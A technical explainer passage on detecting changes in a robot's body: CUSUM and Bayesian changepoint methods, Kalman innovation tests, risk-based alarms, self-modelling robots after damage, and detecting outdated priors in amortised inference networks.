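| Gain after damage | Evidence per reading | Delay, false alarms at most 1 in 1,000 readings | Delay, at most 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 nats | about 4 readings | about 6 |
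| 0.90 | 0.5 nats | about 14 | about 23 |
| 0.95 | 0.125 nats | about 55 | about 92 |

Making false alarms 100 times rarer lengthens the detection delay by only two thirds. The size of the change affects the delay much more, since a drop one quarter as large takes 16 times as long to detect.

CUSUM's advantage is greatest for small changes. A Shewhart chart, an older method from industrial quality control, tests each reading separately. To give one false alarm per 1,000 readings from the intact motor, it would have to raise an alarm only for readings of 0.69 or lower. It would then take about 7 readings on average to detect a gain of 0.80, and about 208 to detect a gain of 0.95.

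In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed comparing such procedures at the same false-alarm rate by their average detection delay in the worst case, meaning the least favourable time for the change and the least favourable readings before it. He proved that CUSUM is optimal by this criterion in the limit of very rare false alarms. Later researchers proved that a slightly modified version is optimal at any false-alarm rate. Both results assume independent readings and known distributions before and after the change.

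The second assumption is a problem for a robot, because nobody knows in advance how much strength a motor will lose. The delays in the table apply only if the engineers guessed the new gain correctly. If they tune CUSUM for a gain of 0.80 and the gain falls only to 0.95, each reading lowers the running total by 1 nat on average, and the robot will probably run for a very long time without an alarm. The opposite mistake is much less serious, because a CUSUM tuned for 0.95 detects a gain of 0.80 in about 8 readings instead of 4. It therefore makes sense to tune CUSUM for the smallest drop that would matter.

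Another of Lorden's ideas avoids the guess. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) describes a monitor that starts a new test with every observation and raises the alarm as soon as any running test rejects "no change". Each test must be able to run indefinitely with a total false-alarm probability of at most α. False alarms are then at least 1/α observations apart on average, and the tests can allow for changes of many sizes.

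The choice of input also affects how well CUSUM works. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) tested it on an electrical fault in a motor, with and without load and background vibration. The first alarm came after the fault in 92 to 97.5% of runs with the raw signals, depending on the conditions, and in at least 99.8% with features that summarise the signals' geometric structure.

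### Innovation tests

Many robots already run a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts each sensor reading from a model of the robot's motion and then corrects its estimate of the robot's state. The difference between the reading and the prediction is the innovation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, recommends monitoring its normalised square:

NIS = innovation² / predicted variance of the innovation

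If the model is right, the NIS of a single sensor follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Like the Shewhart chart, a 5% test on each value is poor at detecting small changes. With the motor at 0.80, about 52% of readings would fail the test, but at 0.95 only 8% would, compared with 5% for an intact motor. The textbook uses single values to reject gross outliers and a moving average to detect slow degradation.

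Squaring the innovation also discards its direction. CUSUM treats a low reading as evidence of a weak motor and a high one as evidence against it, while the NIS counts both as errors. In more complicated systems, this can hide a fault completely. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied planners that use a frozen neural network to predict what the camera will show after each command. A weak actuator moves the robot less, and small movements are easier to predict, so the total prediction error can fall when an actuator weakens.

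Their method calculates how each possible fault, such as a weaker gain or a rotated axis, would alter the network's prediction, and counts only the part of the error that such faults could have produced. They measured detection by the probability that a stretch of faulty operation scores higher than a normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the weakest faults, using the total error gave probabilities between 0.44 and 0.60. Their method beat the best alternative by 0.04 to 0.21, except where every method was near the maximum.

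Münster, Brøndt and colleagues (2026), in *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults*, do something similar for Kalman filters. The filter's own corrections absorb part of a fault, so a constant fault doesn't shift every innovation equally. They therefore calculate hₖ, the shift that a fault of size one would cause in innovation εₖ. With a single sensor and a single possible fault, the test statistic is:

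(Σ hₖεₖ / Sₖ)² / (Σ hₖ² / Sₖ)

Here Sₖ is the predicted variance. This statistic is twice the log-likelihood ratio for the fault size that best fits the data, so the engineers don't need to know that size beforehand. For the motor at 0.80, it grows by an average of 4 per reading, twice the 2 nats per reading in CUSUM.

### Bayesian online changepoint detection

CUSUM and innovation tests don't give the probability that the system has changed. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate a probability distribution over the run length, the time since the last change. With each observation, the run length either grows by one or drops to zero. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) writes out the update, which multiplies three factors and adds the results over all previous run lengths:

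- the probability of moving from the previous run length to the new one
- the probability of the observation, given the data from the current run
- the previous probability of that run length

The first factor comes from the hazard function, the assumed chance of a change at each run length. Suppose the motor can change only once, from 1.0 to 0.80, with a chance of 1 in 1,000 before each reading. If the readings are then all 0.80, the probability that the motor has changed is 0.7% after the first reading and rises to 6%, 32%, 78% and 96% over the next four. With a hazard of 1 in 100,000, reaching the same confidence takes two or three more readings.

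A probability is easier to use in a decision than a CUSUM value, and the full method also allows a range of possible new gains. But the engineers must supply a hazard and a prior for the gain after a change, and either can be wrong. Adams and MacKay also treat the parameters before and after a change as independent. This is reasonable for a snapped cable, but it discards the old self-model even though most of it may still be right. The method also fits gradual wear poorly, because gradual wear has no single changepoint.

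### What the robot may do before the alarm

Until the alarm, the robot acts on the old gain. If it takes one reading per lift and the gain falls to 0.80, it could drop a load that needs a gain of 0.90 on any of about four lifts. With a fall to 0.95, the robot overestimates its strength for about 55 lifts, but only loads that need a gain between 0.95 and 1.0 are at risk.

The robot could use two thresholds, switching to light loads at ln 20, or 3.0, and stopping for inspection at ln 1000. It would then switch to light loads after about 2 readings at 0.80, or about 24 at 0.95. On an intact motor, unnecessary periods of light loads would start at least 20 readings apart on average, which may be acceptable if they are short.

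The robot can also estimate how large a drop it could have missed so far. After a fall or collision, n readings are enough on average to reveal a drop of about 0.10 × √(13.8 / n). This is 0.19 after 4 readings, 0.12 after 10 and 0.05 after 55. The robot could start with loads that a motor weakened by that amount could still hold, and add heavier ones as readings accumulate. It would need an extra safety margin because these figures are averages.

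Li and colleagues measured how a delayed response affects a planner that corrects its commands for the estimated fault once an alarm sounds. In a simulated cube-moving task, the planner succeeded in 43.2% of trials when correction began after one block of movements and 41.0% when it began after four. It succeeded in 37.8% without correction and 52.0% without a fault. Correcting from the start, without waiting for an alarm, raised success by less than one percentage point when there was a fault and lowered it by 7.5 points when there was none, because the planner corrected for faults that didn't exist. The alarms were fast partly because the method pooled data from 50 simulated trials with the same fault. A single robot would collect the same evidence much more slowly.

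A monitor can also track a controller's own uncertainty. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) used a CUSUM to track an uncertainty score for a robot's planned actions. The score spiked briefly during a successful run, but the procedure subtracts a fixed allowance at each step, so the spikes never added up to an alarm. In another run, a pitcher slipped from the gripper and the score rose sharply, triggering an alarm several short action sequences later. The alarm came too late for the robot to catch the pitcher, but soon enough to stop it from continuing the task without the pitcher.

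### How a monitor can miss a change

**A reference that moves with the system can hide slow change.** Suppose the motor's gain falls by 0.001 with every reading, and the robot compares each reading with the average of the previous 20. That average is only about 0.01 above the current gain. A CUSUM set to detect a drop of 0.05 rises on average only if the difference exceeds 0.025, so it would probably not raise an alarm even as the gain fell by half. With a fixed reference of 1.0, it would raise the alarm after roughly 78 readings, when the gain was about 0.92.

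Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, found the same effect in forecasting. They took three frozen forecasting models and five public data streams, including electricity use and road traffic, and added a component that kept correcting the forecasts. They then introduced a lasting change. A detector that monitored the frozen models' errors caught the change within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, with no false alarms in 45 unchanged runs. The same detector raised no alarms when it monitored the corrected forecasts. The corrections had compensated for the change within 96 steps, while the frozen models' error scores stayed at 14 to 17 times their normal level. With realistic feedback, however, the corrected forecasts were less accurate than the frozen ones in 29 of 30 comparisons.

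A frozen reference also has a drawback, because harmless drift accumulates against it too. *Q-TRACE* (2026), which detects attacks on quantum communication links, therefore uses both a fixed and a moving reference. Comparison with the moving reference cancels slow, harmless drift and detects sudden changes. An attack that builds up slowly enough can evade this check, but comparison with the fixed reference eventually detects it. Slow changes are hard to detect in any case. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) reports that in tests on radio interference, a sudden step took a few hundred samples to detect and a gradual change took about ten times as many. Some slow shifts went undetected in about a quarter of runs.

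Feedback can hide a fault from a monitor that checks only whether the arm reaches its target. If the motor's gain is 0.80, a controller that keeps correcting until the arm arrives will raise the command by 25%, and the arm will move normally. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) notes that feedback generally weakens the visible effect of a fault. Comparing the movement with the command the motor actually received can reveal the fault. Even then, *Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration* (2014) shows that, for one type of detector, large commands can raise the detection threshold as well as the fault's effect.

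Li and colleagues introduced a 10° offset in the base joint of a real robot arm. The arm's joint sensors could not register the offset, so a monitor using only those sensors could not have detected it. Their method, which used a wrist camera, estimated the offset at 10.1°.

**The robot avoids the damaged part.** In Münster and colleagues' statistic, hₖ depends on past commands, so a motor that receives no command provides no evidence about its gain, and small commands provide little. If the noise in the measured movement stays the same, halving the command doubles the noise in the gain reading, and detecting a drop to 0.80 takes 14 readings instead of 4. A robot that stops using a joint after a false alarm will also never collect the readings that would show the joint is working. The robot may therefore need to make deliberate test movements in addition to its routine work.

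**The readings are not independent**, which causes false alarms as well as missed changes. Han and colleagues scored a new 96-step forecast at every step, so neighbouring scores shared 95 of their 96 outcomes. On simulated data that never changed, a test with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate raised an alarm in 58 or 59 of 60 runs, compared with 2 or 3 when each score used fresh data. A robot that averaged its last 20 readings after every new one, and treated each average as independent, would have the same problem.

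Responding to a false alarm can do more harm than the alarm itself. One of Han and colleagues' systems reset part of its forecast correction after each alarm. When it received feedback immediately, the researchers had to stop 60 of 450 runs because its errors grew so large, compared with one run without the reset. With delayed feedback, which is more realistic, such failures were rare (2 with the reset and 3 without).

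### Raising the alarm only for harmful changes

A motor that has dropped to 0.95 has changed, but a robot that only lifts light loads may never notice the difference. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should ignore such changes and respond only when performance gets worse by more than a chosen tolerance. They measure performance by the risk, the average of a loss such as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Their procedure has three steps:

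1. Before deployment, use test results to calculate an upper bound U on the system's normal risk.
2. After each new result, calculate a lower bound L on its average risk since monitoring began.
3. Raise the alarm if L exceeds U plus the tolerance.

The lower bound must hold at all times simultaneously, so it is looser than an ordinary confidence bound. This lets the operator check it after every result while keeping the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit. The guarantee requires independent results and a loss with a known maximum, but it does not depend on what kind of change occurs.

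The alarm was tested on a network that recognises handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Of several distortions, only shifting the digits sideways consistently triggered it, although that distortion looks the mildest to a person.

Averaging over the whole period can make the alarm very slow. Suppose a robot normally fails in 5% of lifts, the tolerance is 5 percentage points, and after 1,000 lifts damage raises its failure rate to 25%. Its average since the start passes 10% only after another 334 lifts, about 83 of them failures, and the alarm would come even later. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that Lorden's method of starting a new test at every observation can turn their procedure into a changepoint detector. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) uses a related method and shows that the expected delay is shorter when the increase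 in risk is larger.

A risk-based alarm also requires a record of which actions failed. A robot can usually detect that it dropped a load, but a person may have to check a language model's answers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents PPRM, a method that reduces the number of checks by having a second model label most of the data. PPRM estimates the risk from these automatic labels, measures their error using a few cases with true labels, and subtracts that error from the estimate. The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the second model is poor, though the alarm then comes later.

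At each step in the experiments, the monitor received one case with a true label and 15 without. In an image task, the images gradually became noisier, and in a question-answering task, a small language model received harder questions from step 200 onwards.

| Task | Average risk passes the limit | PPRM alarm | Podkopaev and Ramdas's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | step 600 | about 760 | about 800 |
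| Question answering | step 280 | about 500 | about 530 |

PPRM shortened the detection delay by about 20% in the image task and 12% in the language-model task. It still needed about 220 human-labelled answers after the language model's risk had passed the limit, even though the researchers accepted a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Accepting a lower chance would have lengthened the delay. The test changed the questions while keeping the same model, but the procedure uses only losses, so it could also be used after a model is fine-tuned or quantised.

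A third method in the image comparison used no true labels during monitoring and raised no alarm in the period tested. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues designed it for models that keep updating themselves on unlabelled data (*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, 2025). Such models sometimes collapse to almost zero accuracy without any visible sign. The method compares the updated model's estimated risk with the original model's risk, so the reference stays fixed. It estimates errors from the model's confidence, which can stay high while accuracy falls, as happened in the 4-bit model that Khan and colleagues simulated. The method therefore recalibrates the confidence threshold for each updated model on stored examples with known answers.

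Risk-based alarms respond to failures that have already happened. For the motor, a CUSUM on the gain could raise an alarm while the robot was lifting light loads, before it dropped anything. It would also respond to some changes that never cause a failure, so an operator who can run both might use the gain alarm as a signal to operate the robot more cautiously and the risk alarm to decide when to take it out of service.

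## How a robot finds out what has changed in its body

An alarm on a motor's gain shows that something has changed, but not what. If a robot's leg moves less than expected, the motor may be weak, the joint may have slipped on its shaft, or part of the leg may be missing. Few robots have a separate sensor for each of these faults. A robot can still tell them apart by predicting how each fault would affect the readings it has, then making a movement for which those predictions differ.

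In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that used this method to infer the layout of its own body, and later to find out that it had lost part of a leg. Bongard told Scientific American that such a robot has to learn from few movements. A planetary rover can't go through hundreds of thousands of trials after an accident, because it "may damage itself further or fall off a cliff."

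### Fifteen candidate self-models

The robot had eight motorised leg parts, a sensor on each joint and two tilt sensors on the main body. It used the joint sensors only to confirm that the motors had reached the commanded angles, and learned about its shape entirely from how its body tilted.

Each self-model was a physics simulation of one possible arrangement of the eight parts. The robot repeated four steps:

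1. Perform a movement, chosen at random the first time, and record the tilt.
2. Adjust 15 candidate self-models so that each reproduces all the recorded tilts as closely as possible.
3. Simulate possible next movements on all 15 candidates.
4. Choose the movement on which their predicted tilts disagree most, and start again with that one.

After 16 cycles, the robot took the most accurate candidate and used it to plan how to walk.

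*Accelerating Self-Modeling in Cooperative Robot Teams* (Bongard, 2009) describes a later version in more detail. The robot chooses from 36 movements. In each, one or two motors turn their leg parts down by 30° and the others turn theirs up, so the main body's tilt depends on which parts are lowered. A movement scores higher if the 15 predicted tilts have a larger variance. In each cycle, the program tries to improve each candidate 200 times by changing one of its numbers at random and keeping the change if the predictions then fit the records better.

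The score also includes a penalty for movements with very sensitive outcomes. When the robot balances on two opposite legs, for example, a tiny error in a model can determine whether the simulated body tips over, so a nearly correct model may look badly wrong. To find such movements, the program makes a slightly altered copy of each candidate and checks whether the two behave differently. Bongard calls these movements "dangerous" because they mislead the search, and the score does not measure whether a movement could harm the robot.

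If the sensor readings become unexpected, the robot restarts the cycle, beginning with its best existing model instead of random ones. It keeps the arrangement of parts that it inferred earlier and changes only their sizes.

### Comparison with random movements

The researchers compared this method with two others that chose movements at random. One performed all 16 movements and then fitted the models to all the records. The other refitted the models after every movement. All three used a similar amount of computation. Each method had 30 trials on the intact robot and 30 more after the lower part of one leg had broken off.

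| | Random, fitted at the end | Random, refitted each time | Chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct arrangement of parts, intact robot | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Average model error, intact robot | 9.62 cm (sd 1.47) | 9.70 cm (sd 1.45) | 7.31 cm (sd 1.22) |
| Average error in the damaged leg's length | 5.60 cm (sd 2.98) | 4.55 cm (sd 3.22) | 2.17 cm (sd 0.55) |

Choosing movements by disagreement clearly reduced both kinds of error. The evidence that it finds the correct arrangement more often (13 times out of 30, against 8) is weaker, because a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 18% of the time if the two methods were equally good. Refitting after every random movement made little difference on the intact robot, so the improvement there came from the choice of movements.

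The damaged leg part was 9.7 cm long, so the average error was 22% of its length with chosen movements, compared with 58% and 47% for the random methods. The smaller standard deviation also matters for a robot that gets only one attempt, because it means very bad estimates were rare.

Even the best method got the arrangement of the parts wrong in 17 of 30 trials on the intact robot. The trials after damage avoided this problem because the researchers started them all from one good model, taken from the most successful of the earlier trials. A robot that began with the wrong arrangement would have kept it after the damage, because it could change only the sizes of the parts in its model.

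Koos, Cully and Mouret argue in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) that the method would need many more movements to identify the body reliably. An earlier simulated experiment by Bongard and Lipson needed 600 to 1,500 tests to identify it consistently. Koos and colleagues also report that an external camera measured the real robot's orientation, and warn that noisier onboard sensors could make the inference much harder. In the 2009 version, Bongard measured the tilt by hand to the nearest 0.1°.

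### Why disagreement can stand in for error

A robot can check a self-model only by testing whether it reproduces the sensor readings so far, because the robot's true body is what it is trying to find out. After a few movements, many different models may reproduce those readings equally well.

Disagreement provides further information for a simple mathematical reason. Let pᵢ be candidate i's prediction for a movement, p̄ the average prediction, and t the reading that the real robot would produce. Then:

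average of (pᵢ − t)² = (p̄ − t)² + average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The left side is the candidates' average squared error, which the robot can't know before it moves. The last term is their disagreement, which the robot can calculate in advance. Because (p̄ − t)² is never negative, the average squared error is at least as large as the disagreement. If the candidates disagree strongly about a movement, some of them must be wrong about it, and performing the movement will help show which.

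Suppose a robot commands a joint to turn 30°, but it turns only 24°. One possible explanation is that the motor's gain has dropped to 0.80. Another is that the motor is healthy but the joint has slipped by 6°.

| Command | Prediction of A | Prediction of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 24° | 24° | 0° |
| 60° | 48° | 54° | 6° |
| 0° | 0° | −6° | 6° |
| −30° | −24° | −36° | 12° |

Repeating the 30° command would never separate the two explanations. The −30° command separates them best. With noisy readings, it needs a quarter as many repetitions as the 60° command, because the predictions differ by twice as much.

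Bongard, Zykov and Lipson also tested whether disagreement tracked the self-models' true error. Across the 30 trials that used chosen movements, the rank correlation between the two was 0.425 (p < 0.02). A correlation of 1 would mean that trials with more disagreement always had larger errors, and 0 would mean no tendency either way. Disagreement accounted for about 18% of the variation in the error rankings (0.425 squared). With only 30 trials, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7.

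The researchers took the trial whose candidates agreed most as the most successful. A correlation of this size can support that choice, but it is too weak to show that any particular self-model is correct.

### When all the candidates share a mistake

The term (p̄ − t)² is the error of the average prediction, and the amount of disagreement doesn't limit how large this error can be. If all the candidates make the same wrong prediction, their disagreement is zero, but their error can still be large.

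After it moves, the robot can sometimes tell that none of its candidate explanations is right. Suppose the −30° command turns the joint by exactly −30°. Neither a weak motor nor a slipped joint explains both this result and the earlier 24°. An obstacle that blocks the joint in one direction would explain both, but it isn't among the candidates. A robot should therefore check how well its best candidate fits the readings, as well as how much the candidates disagree.

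The problem is worse when a wrong candidate explanation fits all the data. For example, a joint sensor that reads 20% too low makes a healthy motor look weak after every command, so each further movement would seem to confirm the wrong diagnosis. Adding "faulty sensor" to the list of candidates would at least show that either fault could explain the readings.

In Bongard's 2009 version, every candidate described a robot with eight motorised parts of known mass and shape, attached at right angles, whose motors turned by exactly the commanded angle. In the 2006 trials after damage, the candidates could differ only in the sizes of their parts, and the damage was a shortened leg, so the correct explanation was among the possible candidates. The trials don't show what would have happened with a bent leg or an extra load on the body. The candidates might have fitted the tilts poorly, or they might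 have converged on a wrong leg length that happened to reproduce them.

The 2009 version relaxes the shared assumption that the ground is level and the tilt sensors are accurate. Each candidate has two extra numbers, which it adds to its predicted sideways and forward tilts. These can compensate for a slope or a biased sensor, so the program doesn't have to distort the simulated body to explain either one. They don't show which cause is present, because a 2° slope and a sensor that reads 2° too high have the same effect on the readings.

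Candidates may also agree because the program has made them too similar. In an earlier study, Bongard let candidates exchange parts, which made the results worse because the program had difficulty finding movements on which they disagreed. In the 2009 version, a less accurate candidate can pass parts to a more accurate one, but not the reverse.

Bongard combined this rule with a scheme in which robots of the same design swapped several of their best candidates. After ten cycles, the first six trials with one robot had produced no correct arrangements, the first six with two robots had produced four, and the first six with three had produced five. One physical robot stood in for the whole team. Bongard recorded its tilt in all 36 movements and added different biases and noise for each supposed robot, so the result does not cover real differences between machines.

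T-Resilience, an algorithm developed by Koos and colleagues, does not need a list of possible faults. A six-legged robot keeps a simulation of its undamaged body and learns which gaits the simulation predicts poorly. After each test walk, it records the gap between the predicted and measured distances. A statistical model then estimates the gap for untested gaits from the pattern in which the robot's feet touch the ground in simulation. If gaits that rely on one leg repeatedly cover less distance than predicted, the estimates will lead the robot to avoid similar gaits, even though it never identifies the leg.

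With 25 tests, T-Resilience found better gaits than the researchers' implementation of Bongard's method on a robot with missing legs, broken legs or failed motors. But it does not diagnose the damage, so an operator still has to find out what needs repair.

### Telling a motor fault from a change of shape

A camera provides much more information about a robot's body than two tilt readings do. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues placed five depth cameras around a robot arm and recorded its shape in 7,888 random poses. They used 90% of these to train a network that estimates the distance from a given point in space to the arm's surface, based on the arm's joint angles. The surface is wherever the distance is zero, so the network can be used to draw the whole arm in any pose.

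To detect a change, the researchers compare two errors for the same joint commands:

- the original error, between the predicted shape and the shape that the cameras recorded when the arm was intact
- the current error, between the same prediction and the shape that the cameras record now

The depth images are noisy and the prediction is never perfect, so the original error serves as a baseline. If the current error is much larger, the arm has probably changed.

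Next, the program looks for the cause. It tries many random sets of joint angles and keeps the set for which the self-model best matches the arm's current shape. It then compares these inferred angles with the commands. If one joint's inferred angle is constant or erratic and keeps differing from its command, the program attributes the change to that joint's motor. If all the inferred angles match the commands, the motors must be working and the arm's shape must have changed.

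Chen and colleagues tried this on the real arm with two changes. They unplugged the data cable of the second-last motor, which left its joint at 90°, and they attached a 3D-printed plastic stick to the end of the arm. In both examples they show of each change, the current error was clearly above the original error. With the motor unplugged, the search put the joint at about 90° whatever the command. With the stick attached, the inferred angles closely matched the commands. The method therefore gave the right diagnosis in all four examples.

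The researchers say the method needs only one observation of the arm. One observation can reveal a mismatch, but it takes at least two to see that an angle stays constant while the command changes. A joint stuck at 90° also looks healthy whenever the command is 90°. Choosing the test poses deliberately, as the four-legged robot did, would therefore help.

The weakened motor doesn't fit either of the researchers' categories, because its inferred angle would be about 80% of every command, which is neither constant nor erratic. A plot of inferred angles against commands would make this pattern obvious, but the researchers did not test a partial loss of strength.

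Some changes of shape could also look like motor faults. If a link bends close to a joint, the rest of the arm sits where it would if the joint had turned too far. The search might attribute the bend to an error in the joint angle, and a technician might then replace a healthy motor. Chen and colleagues leave more complex changes, including a motor fault combined with a new shape, to future work.

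### Detecting a broken leg with an onboard camera

Five fixed cameras are practical on a workbench, but a walking robot would leave their view. The legged robot in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* has twelve motors and one camera, which points at the ground. Its self-model takes five recent images and a proposed command, and predicts how the body will move and turn. A second network uses only the images, not the command, to estimate how the body actually moved, so a large gap between the prediction and the estimate suggests that the body no longer responds as it used to.

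The researchers replaced the right hind leg with one whose end piece they had cut in half. The gap grew, and the robot veered to the right when it tried to walk forward. The gap shrank again after the robot relearned its self-model.

This comparison can show that the robot moved unexpectedly, but not which leg is responsible or whether the cause is in the body. In another experiment, the intact robot slipped on scraps of paper scattered over a carpet. Slipping also makes the actual movement differ from the prediction, and the researchers don't report whether their check can be used to distinguish slipping from a broken leg. A fault in the camera could be even harder to identify, because both networks depend on its images.

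### How far these experiments test detection

None of these three experiments measured false alarms. They show that the errors rose after damage, but not how often they rise as much on an intact robot, so the results aren't enough to set a reliable alarm threshold.

The 2006 experiment provides the least evidence about detection. Its cycle can restart after unexpected readings or an external signal, possibly a message from an operator. All 90 trials after damage began with the restart, so they tested whether the robot could identify the damage once it was looking for it. In the other two experiments, the system calculated the mismatch itself, but the researchers knew when they had changed the robot.

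In *RAPT*, by contrast, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) ran their monitor throughout each trial on a humanoid robot and measured false alarms as well as detections.

| Robot | Changes tested on the real machine | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with 15 self-models | One broken leg part | Not measured |
| Arm with five cameras | An unplugged motor and an added stick | Not measured |
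| Legged robot with one camera | One leg with a shortened end | Not measured |
| Humanoid with RAPT | 63 runs with many kinds of fault or disturbance | 1 in 15 normal runs |

RAPT uses a recurrent network trained on simulated runs without faults. Fifty times a second, the network predicts an expected value and a variance for each sensor channel, and readings that are improbable under this prediction get high scores. The researchers calibrated the alarm thresholds on three one-minute runs of the real robot. RAPT raises an alarm if one channel's score exceeds its highest calibration value by more than five standard deviations, or if the average score over all channels passes a similar limit. The researchers also added a simple check for readings outside the normal range.

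The 63 abnormal runs included motor failures, extra loads, collisions, pushes and communication delays. RAPT with the range check detected 56 of them. The other detectors that the researchers tested on all the recordings each detected at most 18 and raised at least two false alarms in the 15 normal runs. RAPT's only false alarm came during a deliberately difficult ten-minute run.

With one false alarm in 15 runs, the true false-alarm rate for similar runs could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 32%. All the trials used one robot over a short period, so they don't show how the monitor would respond to months of wear. The calibration runs must come from a healthy robot, or the monitor will treat an existing fault as normal.

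RAPT can also help locate a fault. The scores show which channels are abnormal, and a further calculation traces when the problem began. Munn and colleagues gave this evidence to a language model, which chose a cause from 21 categories. They tested this on 16 detected failures, most of them gradual or hard to interpret. When the model was also given a camera image, its first choice was right in 12 cases, and the correct cause was among its top three in all 16. Like the self-models, the language model could choose only from causes that someone had listed. Munn and colleagues warn that ambiguous or combined faults may still need an expert.

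They also argue against relying on disagreement alone for detection. Methods that compare several networks can miss a change when the robot's policy remains confident but wrong, and they need more computation, which is a problem when the robot has only 20 milliseconds for each control step.

### The state of the field in 2026

Nguyen and colleagues regard deciding when to adapt as a central unsolved problem for humanoid robots. A worn motor or a new load may at first show up only as worse performance. They see self-models and monitors such as RAPT as ways to detect the mismatch, but point out that most systems handle only one type of change at a time. A deployed robot may face a heavier load and an unfamiliar floor on the same day.

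They also warn that an outdated body model can undermine other safeguards, such as testing each change to the control software in simulation before the robot uses it.

No benchmark yet tests whether a humanoid can adapt to changes in its own body. Of the nine sets of benchmarks, simulators and datasets that Nguyen and colleagues list, only one covers lifelong learning, and it changes the tasks instead of the robot. They propose four measures for a future benchmark: how quickly the robot recovers after a change, how much performance it loses in the meantime, how much it forgets, and how often it breaks safety limits. None of the four directly counts how often an intact robot falsely detects a change in its body.

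## Checking priors that are stored inside a trained network

The four-legged robot had 15 explicit self-models, and a program could inspect and correct each one. Many newer systems have nothing comparable to inspect. Their prior comes from the examples developers trained them on, and after training it exists only in the network's weights.

### A prior without a formula

Amortised inference means training a network on simulated data so that it outputs a posterior directly. For the motor, an engineer would draw thousands of gains from the prior, simulate five readings for each, and train the network to infer the gain from the readings. Training can take a long time, but the network then handles each new set of readings almost instantly.

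The engineer needs only a program that draws values from the prior, not a formula for their probabilities. This allows very complicated simulators, but it rules out methods such as power-scaling, which need the prior's density at each value. Because the prior is stored in the network's weights, an outdated prior means the weights are outdated too, and the prior can't be replaced separately.

*BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for amortised inference, contrasts this with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the standard way of sampling from a posterior. MCMC evaluates the prior and the likelihood afresh for each dataset. If it converges, it returns the posterior of the stated model, even if that model describes reality poorly. For the weakened motor, that would be the familiar 0.889, which is wrong but has a known explanation. A network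 that receives data unlike its training data can output something that is not the posterior of any stated model, in which case its error bars have no clear meaning.

If the engineer simulated 10,000 intact motors, only about 14 sets of readings would average 0.80 or less, and probably none would average 0.70 or less. The network would have very few examples from which to learn the right answer for a damaged motor.

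Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025) report a severe failure in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*. They trained a network on 1,024 simulated datasets with ten unknowns. Each unknown had a normal prior with mean 0 and sd 1, and the measurement noise had an sd of 1. When all ten measurements were close to 2, the correct posterior for each unknown had a mean of about 1 and an sd of 0.71, but the network's posterior collapsed to almost zero width. Such data are only moderately unusual, since about 3% of datasets from the training simulator would be at least as improbable.

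In meta-learning, a system learns its prior from a set of training tasks. Jose, Park and Simeone (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Epistemic Uncertainty in Bayesian Meta-learning*, derive a bound on the error caused by scarce data. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of training tasks grows, and the other shrinks as the system collects data on the new task. They assume that the new task belongs to the same class as the training tasks. A system trained on a million intact robots would therefore learn the prior for intact robots very precisely, but the bound would not apply to a broken one.

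Some methods change a network's prior after training. Kühmichel and colleagues suggest giving the network the width of the prior as an extra input during training, so that a user can vary it later. *PriorGuide* (2025) and *Spectra* (2026) adapt an already trained network to a new prior. *Guidance for Prior Change via Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) does this with a second, lightweight network that estimates the ratio between the new and old priors. All these methods require someone to know that the prior is outdated and to supply a better one.

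### A detector for simulation gaps

A simulation gap is a difference between the process that generated the training data and the one that generates the real data. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) warns that this gap can cause a "silent failure". Its example is a network that estimates storm surges and confidently underestimates the peak of a rare Category 5 storm.

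Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, developed a detector for such gaps. They count a wrong prior as a gap even if the data model is right, because a network trained with the wrong prior practises on the wrong data. Their method has five steps:

1. Train two networks together on simulated data. A summary network compresses each dataset into a few numbers, and an inference network turns those numbers into a posterior. An extra term in the training objective pushes the summaries of simulated data towards a standard normal distribution.
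2. Simulate new datasets and compute their summaries.
3. Compute the summaries of the real data with the same network.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets of summaries.
5. Repeat the comparison many times with simulated data in place of the real data, to find out how large the distance gets by chance. Raise an alarm if the real distance is in the top 5%.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a function κ that is large for two similar summaries and close to zero for very different ones:

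MMD² = average κ within the simulated set + average κ within the real set − 2 × average κ between the sets

If both sets come from the same distribution, summaries from different sets are about as similar as summaries from the same set, so the MMD is close to zero. The calculation needs no formula for the prior and no real data with known answers.

For the motor, one ideal summary would be the distance of the average reading from 1.0 in predictive standard deviations, because this follows a standard normal distribution when the prior is right. The five readings would give −2.98, so the detector would raise an alarm. In this simple case, the detector repeats the classical conflict test with a summary the network has learned. It's more useful when nobody knows which summary to use, as with images or long time series.

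### Errors that the detector caught and missed

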